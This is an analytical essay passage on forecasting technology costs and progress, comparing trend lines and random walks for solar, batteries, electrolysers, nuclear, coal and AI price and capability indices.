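Way and colleagues' forecasts start from 2020. In their fast path, the median costs of solar, wind and batteries at first keep falling at close to their long-run rate, which Way and colleagues estimate at near 10% a year for each. At that rate, costs fall 41% in five years. The table compares this with the averages that IRENA and BloombergNEF published for 2020 and 2025. IRENA has since revised some of its older figures, so the changes are approximate.

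| Technology | 2020, in 2025 dollars | 2025 | Change over five years | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity (per kWh) | 7.0 cents | 4.4 cents | −37% | −9% |
| Onshore wind electricity (per kWh) | 4.8 cents | 3.3 cents | −31% | −7% |
| Offshore wind electricity (per kWh) | 10.3 cents | 7.8 cents | −24% | −5% |
| Battery packs (per kWh of storage) | $169 | $108 | −36% | −9% |

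All four costs fell more slowly than 10% a year. The shortfall is small for solar and batteries. In log terms, the solar cost ended 0.06 above the median forecast, and the typical error of a five-year forecast is several times that. The wind forecast missed by more, but Way and colleagues treated wind as one technology, and onshore turbines produce most of the world's wind power.

The totals include large swings in individual years. The cost of solar electricity fell by 12% in 2023, according to *IRENA*, a PV Tech article about an earlier edition of the agency's report. The cost then stayed flat for two years. A forecast made at the end of 2023 with a drift of −0.10 would have been about a fifth too low by 2025. That error is about one standard deviation for a two-year forecast, so the pause is not yet evidence that the trend has changed.

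Battery prices also fell unevenly. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives average pack prices of $139 per kilowatt-hour in 2023, $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025. Prices therefore fell 17% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, or 20% and 8% after BloombergNEF's adjustment for inflation.

The average also combines quite different products. Packs for stationary storage, used on the grid or in buildings, fell by 45% in 2025 to $70 per kilowatt-hour, according to ESS News' *BNEF*, while the average for all packs fell by 8%. An accurate forecast of the average could therefore have been badly wrong about the batteries that grid operators buy. An installed four-hour storage system for the grid cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour, nearly 30% less than a year earlier, as SolarQuarter (2026) reports from IRENA's data, so the pack makes up about half the cost of the system.

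Over a longer period, battery prices fell faster than the long-run rate that Way and colleagues cite. The average pack price in 2025 was 93% below its 2010 level, a fall of about 16% a year. A forecaster in 2010 who assumed a fall of 10% a year would have predicted a 2025 price about three times the actual one.

### The plateau of the 2000s

Solar modules cost $4.08 a watt in 2001, in 2015 dollars, according to Kavlak and colleagues, and still cost around $4 in 2008. The price stayed high mainly because of a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make solar cells. Polysilicon producers had built their plants mostly to serve chipmakers. When German and Spanish subsidies sharply increased demand for solar power, the price of polysilicon rose many times over, and new plants took years to build. By 2012 the shortage was over and modules cost $1.08 a watt.

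Nagy and colleagues made their forecast soon after prices peaked. They attributed the rise partly to material costs and noted that industry experts expected it to be short-lived. Their trend line did not start from the high current price, so they forecast a sharp drop in the first year.

The trend line did better than the random walk here. At a drift of −0.121 a year, a cost of $4.08 in 2001 falls to $1.08 in 2012, the actual cost that year. The match is partly circular, because Lafond and colleagues estimated the drift from data that include these years. A random walk with the same drift, starting from $4 in 2008, would have given a median of about $2.50 for 2012, more than twice the actual cost and about two standard deviations above it.

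The random walk failed because it treats every shock as permanent, and this one was temporary. Silicon makers responded to high prices by building plants, which brought the price back down. The same may happen with memory chips after the shortage of 2025 and 2026. But in 2008 nobody could tell from the price series alone how much of the plateau would reverse, or when. A forecaster would have needed to know the price of polysilicon and how many new plants were under construction.

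The plateau also widened the ranges of later forecasts, because it raised Farmer and Lafond's estimate of volatility for solar modules. The range that contained the 2025 Chinese price was therefore wide partly because of a shortage that had ended more than a decade earlier.

### The glut since 2023

A second polysilicon shortage began in 2021. Quartz reported that solar prices rose slightly early that year as the cost of polysilicon rose sharply, and Way and colleagues mention supply shortages at the time of writing. Manufacturers again expanded, this time until they could make far more modules than the world was installing. Module prices fell by about half in 2023 and kept falling in 2024, and the largest Chinese makers reported heavy losses.

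Part of that fall therefore reflects lower profit rather than lower cost. For example, a maker with a full cost of $0.125 a watt that sells at $0.10 is selling at 20% below cost. If the glut ends and the maker earns a 10% margin again, the price rises to about $0.14, an increase of nearly 40% without any change in the technology.

Even with such a correction, the price would have fallen much faster than forecast over the long run. The inflation-adjusted price fell by about 18% a year, from $0.82 in 2013 to $0.10 in 2025. If the 2025 price had been $0.14, the fall would have been about 16% a year, compared with the forecast of 9.5%. The true correction is probably smaller, because prices in 2013 were also depressed after an earlier glut, in which Suntech, one of China's largest makers, went bankrupt.

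Whether a price below cost counts as progress depends on what the price is used for. Someone who builds a solar farm during the glut gets cheap modules, and the farm will produce cheap electricity for decades. A forecaster predicting module prices in ten years should start from the production cost, because no industry can lose money for that long. This is especially important in a random walk, which uses the latest figure both as its starting point and to estimate the trend.

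Costs are harder to see than prices, and "below cost" can mean below a factory's running cost (materials, labour and electricity) or below the full cost, which also includes the factory itself. Once a factory exists, its owner loses less by running it than by closing it as long as the price covers the running cost, so the price can stay between the two levels for years. During that time nobody has a reason to build new factories, and the price recovers only after demand grows or old factories close. Makers who replace old equipment during the slump may lower their costs, so some of the price fall can become permanent.

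Lafond and colleagues warn that price data are biased whenever prices and costs grow at different rates, for example when firms price low to win customers. Their solar series consists of average selling prices, as do most public series.

Batteries raise the same problem. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 fall to overcapacity, intense competition and a shift to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper chemistry, and notes that battery metal prices rose during the year. Overcapacity and competition lower prices by reducing profits, which could recover, while the shift in chemistry reduces costs and will probably last. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

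### Energy models and expert opinion

Governments have relied mostly on other kinds of forecast. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, produce the scenarios that guide much of climate policy. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine teams that run such models, of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

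The difference compounds over ten years.

| Yearly fall in solar system cost, 2010 to 2020 | Cost in 2020, as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% |
| 6% (upper limit of all projections) | 54% |
| 10% (long-run rate) | 35% |
| 15% (actual) | 20% |

The average projection was almost four times too high. A simple extrapolation at the long-run rate would also have been too high, but by a factor of less than two. The modellers intended their outputs as projections of what would happen under given assumptions, not as forecasts. Way and colleagues blame limits that modellers impose, such as minimum costs and maximum growth rates, which always make clean energy look more expensive. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), a data paper, notes that many published projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

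Another common method is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares such estimates with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. It covers six energy technologies that had both expert estimates and cost data, and checks both kinds of forecast, made from various past years, against the costs observed in 2019.

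The two laws' forecast ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and social and market forces had changed the energy sector. The polysilicon shortage may be a simpler explanation for part of the solar result, because it had raised the price from which a forecast made around 2008 would have started.

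The comparison covers only six technologies, and they share policies and suppliers, so their errors are probably related. Way later led the study that applied the stochastic experience curve to the energy transition, so a replication by others is desirable.

Farmer and Lafond found the experts' record mixed. Individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked too narrow next to the random walk's. But the estimates that researchers collected from experts in 2008 of the chance that modules would cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030 were broadly similar to Farmer and Lafond's estimate of 75%. Chinese modules fell below that price years before 2030.

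Experts may also have social reasons to be cautious. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that fast. Way and colleagues' figures show an 80% fall from 2010 to 2020.

The laws need a record of past costs, which a new technology may not have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes an approach by Sievert and colleagues (2024) in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. The researchers convert these ratings into a range of learning rates from similar technologies. The paper reports that the resulting cost ranges for solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging,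 but a wide range can easily overlap with actual costs, and the designers of the test could see the long track records of all three technologies.

### Differences between countries

All these forecasts are for world averages, which few buyers pay. In 2025, according to BloombergNEF, an average battery pack cost $84 per kilowatt-hour in China, about $121 in North America (44% more) and about $131 in Europe (56% more). Solar electricity cost $65 per megawatt-hour in Germany and $59 in Europe, compared with the world average of $44.

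We can convert such gaps into years of progress. If battery prices fall by 9% a year, a price 56% above China's is about five years behind. At the same rate, German solar electricity is about four years behind the world average. Way and colleagues found that solar power took less than a decade to fall from the 95th to the 5th percentile of costs across places. This suggests that an expensive country reaches today's lowest costs within about ten years.

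That reasoning assumes that every country follows the same path with a delay, but only some gaps close this way. Germany will always get less sun than Spain or Chile, and tariffs can keep a price gap open for as long as a government wants. The gap in battery prices is currently widening, since Chinese prices fell by 13% in 2025 and the world average fell by 8%.

The world average cost can also change when no country's costs do. If solar electricity costs $40 in one country and $65 in another, and each builds half of the new plants, the average is $52.50. If the cheaper country's share rises to 70%, the average falls to $47.50, a drop of almost 10%. Such shifts can be large, since China built close to two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. A national planner who applies the world trend to local costs would then predict a fall that doesn't happen.

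### Electrolysers

Way and colleagues tested their method on past data for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. Most later costs of the first three lay within the 95% forecast ranges. Electrolysers were the hardest to forecast because their cost series is short and volatile, which made the forecasts less accurate and the ranges wide.

The fast path relies on two decades of rapid growth in deployment, which adds to the uncertainty. According to *The structure of technological learning*, developers had announced projects totalling 520 gigawatts by 2024, but only 20 gigawatts had reached a final investment decision. If most of the rest is never built, Wright's law predicts much higher costs than in the fast path.

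It is also unclear whether to count electrolysers as one technology. The two main types are alkaline electrolysers, which use cheap materials such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which need platinum and iridium. The chemical industry has used alkaline units for decades, so about 23 gigawatts of them are installed, compared with about 1 gigawatt of PEM units. Chinese alkaline stacks, the core units in which the reaction takes place, cost about $100 per kilowatt.

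*The structure of technological learning* calculates how much the world would have to spend on electrolyser stacks to cut the cost of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt at a learning rate of 20%. Halving the cost at that rate takes 3.1 doublings of cumulative production, or growth by a factor of 8.6. If producing either of the two types of electrolyser lowers the cost of both, their combined cumulative production has to grow from 24 to about 200 gigawatts. If only PEM production lowers the cost of PEM stacks, it has to grow from 1 to about 9 gigawatts.

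| Target cost of a PEM stack | If both types learn together | If PEM learns separately |
|---|---|---|
| $300 per kilowatt | about 200 GW, $60 billion | about 9 GW, $3 billion |
| $100 per kilowatt | 6,180 GW, $890 billion | 287 GW, $41 billion |

The learning rate is the same in both columns, but the larger starting total makes the spending about 20 times as high. In practice, a forecaster would estimate the learning rate from past data, and the estimate would depend on which units the data included. PEM electrolysis is so young that there are too few data to determine either the learning rate or which units to group together.

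Stacks also account for less than half the cost of a hydrogen plant. The rest is supporting equipment, engineering and construction, and much of what builders learn about these may stay in one country. With a learning rate of 10% for these items, American costs in 2030 differ by about $215 per kilowatt depending on whether the country learns from projects worldwide or only from its own. The difference is negligible in China, where these costs are already low.

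Together, the assumptions about stacks and construction change the estimated cost of American hydrogen by up to about $0.75 per kilogram. Hydrogen made from natural gas in the United States costs around $1 per kilogram, so what a forecaster counts as experience could determine whether they expect electrolysers to compete.

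## Trends in AI prices and capabilities

Forecasters now extend trends in artificial intelligence in much the same way. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. This was above the index's earlier trend of about 14 points a year.

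A third series tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete. Forecasters usually fit trend lines to these series, and no published study appears to have fitted a random walk with drift to any of them.

### The price of a benchmark score

Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way at different dates to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price fell roughly 100-fold a year in this example, much faster than the average.

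A 13-fold yearly fall in price is a drift of −2.56, compared with −0.50 for transistors. Cheaper chips explain little of the fall, since computation per dollar has recently taken two years or more to double. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis, with data since 2023.

The drift slows over time. The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If the slowdown is steady, the cost falls about 350-fold in the first two years. Extending that average rate gives another 350-fold fall over the next two years, but the later rate of 4.7-fold a year gives only 22-fold.

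*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices, using an index that covers the whole market rather than only the cheapest model at each score. At constant capability, the price per token (the unit of text that providers charge for) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months when new models entered the market, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they cannot test the 13-fold estimate.

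The unit is a problem here too. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the yearly fall in log price by 0.4 to 0.5 under two of three statistical treatments. Prices may also understate costs. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices, much as manufacturers' losses accounted for part of the fall in solar prices.

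Buyers do not necessarily spend less when AI prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running the best models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as older levels of performance got cheaper.

### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit research organisation, estimates how long skilled people need for each of 228 tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone.

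The growth rate depends heavily on where the record starts. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Record starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 290-fold |

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts supported using all the available history, which here gives the slowest rate. That rate soon looked too slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a January 2026 forecast for the end of the year, with a median horizon of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Starting from that horizon, even the slowest rate in the table gives 38 hours by the end of December.

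METR's measurements can't settle the matter, because METR considers those above 16 hours unreliable and last added a model in May 2026. Lower measurements are also imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4. That interval spans about eight months of progress at the rate since 2023. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

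The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A random walk with one drift and one volatility would treat these two tenfold increases as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the measured horizons, but they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same relationship.

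### A forecast from 21 months of records

The ECI is the easiest of the three series to use in a worked example, because Epoch AI publishes its dates and scores. Its scale is arbitrary, and according to Globaia, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The record rises in a nearly straight line, so there is no need to take its logarithm.

The modern part of the record begins in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini became the first reasoning model to hold it, at 136.64 points. Twelve more records follow, the last being Claude Fable 5 at 162.48 in June 2026. The record rose 25.84 points in 1.74 years, a drift of 14.9 points a year.

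The records came 16 to 104 days apart, so the volatility calculation has to allow for the unequal gaps. Over a gap of s years, a random walk with drift µ and volatility K moves by µs on average, with variance K²s. The first step, from o1-mini to o1, took 0.263 years and added 6.03 points, compared with the 3.91 implied by the drift. Squaring the difference and dividing by the gap gives about 17. Adding up this figure for all twelve steps and dividing by 11 gives 21.2, so K is 4.6 points.

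The forecast variance is the usual K²(τ + τ²/m), with m replaced by the 1.74 years of the record. More than 1.74 years ahead, the second term, which comes from uncertainty about the drift, is larger than the first. A 95% interval for the drift runs from 7 to 23 points a year. The table starts from June 2026 and includes, for comparison, the range from a trend line fitted to the same 13 scores.

| Years ahead | Random walk, median | Random walk, 95% range | Trend line, 95% range | Share of random-walk variance due to the drift estimate |
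|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 165–190 | 173–180 | 37% |
| 2 | 192 | 171–213 | 186–195 | 53% |
| 3 | 207 | 178–236 | 199–210 | 63% |
| 5 | 237 | 192–281 | 225–241 | 74% |

After three years, the random walk's range is 58 points wide, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The trend line's range is a fifth as wide.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026 with a score of 174, is a first test of both forecasts. The random walk forecasts 168.7 for that date with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the score is 1.6 standard deviations above the forecast. Scores that high should occur about 7% of the time. The trend line forecasts 167.9 with a standard deviation of 1.4, which puts the score more than four standard deviations above it. A forecaster using the trend line would conclude that progress has sped up, but under the random walk the score is only mildly surprising.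 The comparison is rough because the index moved to a new statistical model five days before the release, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and such refits can shift scores by a few points.

The earlier steps favour a line over a random walk, but twelve steps are too few to decide. After allowing for the gaps, successive steps have a correlation of about −0.5, as independent scatter around a line would produce. Errors in the scores would also produce a negative correlation, even in a random walk.

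A close fit to a line also does not show which of the two models is right. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR's regression of log horizon on release date has an R² of 0.98, so the line accounts for 98% of the variance in log horizon. The ECI line has the same R², yet the two models' estimates of the uncertainty three years ahead differ by a factor of five.

Most published forecasts extrapolate a trend line rather than use a random walk. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the index, extends the trend by three years to October 2028 and converts the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits lines to METR's horizons and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range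 of dates. Resampling points around a line treats each model's deviation as temporary. The method also omits models with horizons above 16 hours, which tends to flatten the line by removing the highest values.

### Why a record of the best model misleads

The index tracks the best score so far, so it cannot fall, but a random walk with the drift and volatility above would fall in about 18% of months. The random walk would be very unlikely to fall over a full year, so this mismatch matters mainly for short forecasts. The lowest price for a given score has a similar bias, since a new model changes it only by being cheaper.

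The record score also tends to overstate the best model's capability. Each ECI score has a 90% interval of roughly plus or minus three points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8. If five equally good models have independent errors of that size, the highest score will be about two points too high on average, which is equivalent to nearly two months of progress. As more companies release strong models, the expected overstatement grows and adds a little to the drift.

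Releases are also uneven. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023, which Epoch AI called a record run in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The model that displaced it scored only 0.32 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro held the top score for 16 days in 2025. Companies choose when to release models, so they may still be making progress when the top score stays flat for a year. A forecast made late in such a pause starts too low and underestimates the drift.

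Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots METR's series as a running maximum over 26 models. METR skips some releases, including GPT-5.5, so the series shows only the best model that METR has measured. Using every release, or the best score at fixed yearly dates, would reduce some of these problems. However, yearly dates would leave only two or three changes since 2023, and the random-walk method needs at least four.

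### Time or spending?

As with solar power, it is unclear whether AI would keep improving at the same rate if investment slowed. Spending on computing has grown so steadily that past data provide little evidence either way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples.

Suppose that spending has always tripled each year and that the time horizon doubles every 131 days. By Sahal's identity, the horizon then grows as the 1.76th power of spending, whether annual or cumulative. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in three years under each law.

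| Spending over the next three years | Progress follows time (Moore) | Follows cumulative spending (Wright) | Follows annual spending (Goddard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 330-fold | 330-fold | 330-fold |
| Grows 50% a year | 330-fold | 22-fold | 8-fold |
| Stays at today's level | 330-fold | 7-fold | no growth |

The laws diverge much faster than they did for solar modules, because past spending is small compared with current spending when the total triples every year.

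*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that spending on computing also produces better algorithms, and that time horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates since 2019. It derives from this that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI systems would manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend line implies. The paper's model rules out AI speeding up its own development without more compute. The two constant growth rates would also fit progress that depended only on time, so the conclusion depends on the theory and on limited experiments.

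The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has moved in the same direction. In *Beyond The Last Horizon* it defended extrapolation by arguing that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". Its later model relates time horizons to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of release dates. The forecast therefore falls if investment slows and rises if AI speeds up research.

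In an online discussion of that model, one critic argued that a straight line against time works better until investment stops or AI greatly accelerates research. The critic tested this on transistors up to 2010. Progress fitted annual revenue and investment poorly, cumulative investment better, and calendar years slightly better still. These were informal charts, and time and cumulative investment both increased smoothly, so a small difference in fit is weak evidence about cause. The critic expected cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, but suspected that this was because companies cut investment when progress slowed.

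Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment should leave the trend alone if a massive one would break it. The critic's side suggested that some research must happen in sequence, which takes calendar time, and that the other influences may roughly cancel out unless they are very large. A third participant thought that Wright's law suited the cost per token, with total tokens served as the measure of experience, but knew of no definitive public data to test this.

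### Moore's law as a template

People extrapolated technological trends to predict a transformation long before these series existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the habit to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 built a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling of coal extraction. Adams later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar extrapolations from the exponential improvement of computer hardware. Vinge argued in 1983 that a radical transformation was more certain than the technical process that would cause it.

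Kurzweil accepted that each technology eventually slows along an S-curve, but held that another with a steeper curve always replaces it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Fisher and Severini object that this turns an observation about microchips into a claim about the direction of history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a weaker claim, that the transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. A random walk fitted to past data allows for shocks to those trends, but it can't show whether superintelligence is feasible.

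Fisher and Severini also argue that believing in the transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. If AI progress follows spending, a widely believed forecast could therefore help cause the progress it predicts, as some people say Moore's law did in the chip industry.

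## Where the models break down

Moore's and Wright's laws, and the random walks built on them, assume that a cost falls at a roughly constant rate, either per year or per doubling of production. But some costs have never fallen, others fell for decades and then rose, and progress in computing sped up for most of a century.

### Costs that do not fall

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs showed no significant fall, but their trends differed. Brazilian ethanol got cheaper by about 5% a year, as fast as several chemicals they kept, but its cost varied too much for the trend to pass their significance test. Crude oil and petrol had drifts close to zero. American nuclear electricity had a drift of +0.13, a rise of about 14% a year.

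Coal's price history resembles oil's. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much in 2015 as in 1890. Farmer and Lafond also mention work with other collaborators on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed tenfold in price over a century.

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, attribute the lack of a trend in coal prices to trading. If everyone knew that coal would be 10% cheaper next year, traders could sell borrowed coal now and buy it back later at a profit, and their sales would lower the price at once. Trading therefore prevents large predictable trends, but not slow ones or surprises such as the sharp price rise in 1973 and 1974, which followed an oil embargo and came ahead of an expected miners' strike.

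One test for a random walk fits a model in which each year's log price equals φ times the previous year's, plus a constant and a shock. A random walk has φ = 1. The estimate was 0.956, give or take 0.053, with yearly shocks of about 0.08, so the data are consistent with a random walk without drift. They are also consistent with a price that slowly returns to its normal level, since at φ = 0.956 half of any shock would fade within about 15 years. The typical error of a 50-year forecast would be a factor of 1.8 if the price follows a random walk and 1.3 if it returns to its normal level.

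A random walk with zero drift can describe coal prices reasonably well. Wright's law doesn't help predict them, because the price is about the same after more than a century of mining experience.

### Nuclear power

A drift of +0.13 over the 20 years of Farmer and Lafond's nuclear series multiplies the cost by about 12. Elsewhere they describe the increase as a doubling or tripling, apparently from a different series. The larger figure is close to the estimate in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) that American construction costs per watt rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. French costs at least doubled. For several decades, expert forecasts of American costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

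Nuclear construction costs did not rise everywhere. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, summarises data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. The institute calls the United States an outlier and reports much milder increases in many countries and a continuous fall in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the plants. It concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

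In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) interpret the same data differently. In their view, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in every country except South Korea, whose figures come from its own utility and have not been independently audited. They also object to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction. At 8% interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $100 costs $122 on completion if the owner spreads the spending evenly over five years, and $151 if it takes ten. Longer construction can therefore raise the true cost by almost a quarter without changing the overnight cost.

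China is a second exception. Liu and colleagues found that overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, had halved there by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since. They mainly credit the replacement of imports with domestic components, some of which cost half as much, along with stable regulation and cheap state finance. A Chinese reactor takes five to six years to build and a French or American one about twice as long, so including interest would widen the cost gap between them.

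Even China's reactor costs do not fit Wright's law well. They had been falling, but they stayed flat as Chinese firms built about 30 reactors in a push that began in 2005. The fall may have ended because replacing an imported part with a cheaper local one lowers the cost only once.

Published learning rates for nuclear fission range from 2% to 15% depending on the country and the design, according to *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), and some are negative, meaning costs rose with experience. A forecaster would therefore have little basis for choosing one rate for a new country. Construction practices seem to matter more than the number of reactors built. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) attributes the overruns to falling productivity on building sites, design changes that the American regulator ordered during construction, and recent Western projects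 that began with unfinished designs.

### A floor under the cost

A technology can improve steadily and still reach a cost floor if one of its inputs does not get cheaper. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $80 is for a part that gets 10% cheaper every year and $20 is for a raw material whose price stays flat. The product's cost will fall toward $20 but not below it.

| Year | Improving part | Raw material | Total | Fall in total over the next year |
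|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80.00 | $20 | $100.00 | 8.0% |
| 5 | $47.20 | $20 | $67.20 | 7.0% |
| 10 | $27.90 | $20 | $47.90 | 5.8% |
| 20 | $9.70 | $20 | $29.70 | 3.3% |
| 30 | $3.40 | $20 | $23.40 | 1.4% |

The total cost falls more and more slowly, even though the improving part keeps improving at the same rate. A forecaster who extended the average trend of the first ten years would predict a cost of $11 in year 30. The actual cost is $23.40, and it can never fall below $20.

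The volatility also changes. If the raw material's price fluctuates by 8% a year, as coal's does, it moves the total cost by 1.6% in year 0 and 6.8% in year 30. A random walk with constant drift and volatility would therefore overestimate progress and underestimate the later swings.

American coal power followed this pattern. McNerney and colleagues split the cost of coal-fired electricity into fuel, plant construction, and operation and maintenance. Between 1902 and 1970, the total fell from about 30 cents to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006 dollars. Higher thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity, accounted for 55% of the fall, and fuller use of the plants accounted for 26%.

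The earliest coal plants converted less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. The average reached about a third by the 1960s and then stopped rising. Efficiency can't rise tenfold again, and going from 33% to 43% would lower fuel costs by only 23%. After the 1960s, fuel costs mostly followed the price of coal, which McNerney and colleagues call a "fluctuating floor". Between 1968 and 1978, higher coal prices alone raised the cost of coal power by 64%.

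Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost of coal-fired electricity. If all other costs fell to zero, the electricity would be about 60% cheaper, a reduction that solar modules achieve in about nine years at their long-run rate. Adding carbon capture equipment would not remove the floor set by fuel costs, because the plants would still burn coal.

### Designs with many connected parts

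Some technologies improve slowly without any such floor. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains this with a model of a product with many components, each of which affects some of the others. In each attempt at improvement, a randomly chosen component and every component that depends on it get new random costs. Engineers keep the change only if the group's total cost falls.

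Larger groups of interdependent components are harder to improve. Suppose a new cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and every component costs a tenth of that maximum. A change to a component that affects nothing else succeeds 10% of the time. A change to a group of three succeeds only if their new costs add up to less than 0.3 of the maximum, which has a probability of 0.3³/6, or 0.45%.

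The cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(hd), where d is the number of components in a group and h measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If attempts grow in proportion to production, this is Wright's law. The table uses h = 1.

| Components in a group, d | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
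| 2 | 2% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 13% |

The total number of components affects how long a product takes to reach its long-run learning rate, but not the rate itself. In real designs, the groups of components that must change together differ in size. A component can improve through a successful change to any component that affects it, so the smallest group involved in such a change sets its pace. In the long run, the slowest component sets the pace of the whole product. The group size d also depends on whether an analyst counts whole systems or individual parts, which makes a learning rate hard to calculate from a blueprint.

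The model can explain why a complex technology improves slowly, but not why nuclear power got more expensive. In the model, costs never rise because engineers reject every change that would raise them, but real builders have to follow new safety rules even when those rules raise costs.

Engineers also have fewer chances to try something new when workers assemble a product on site. A gigawatt of capacity takes one large reactor or about 2.5 million solar panels of 400 watts. Koomey and colleagues distinguish between the gains from making each unit bigger, which reactor builders pursued, and those from making many units in a factory, which have proved far larger. They argue that global experience matters less for reactors than for solar panels because each country has its own regulations and institutions.

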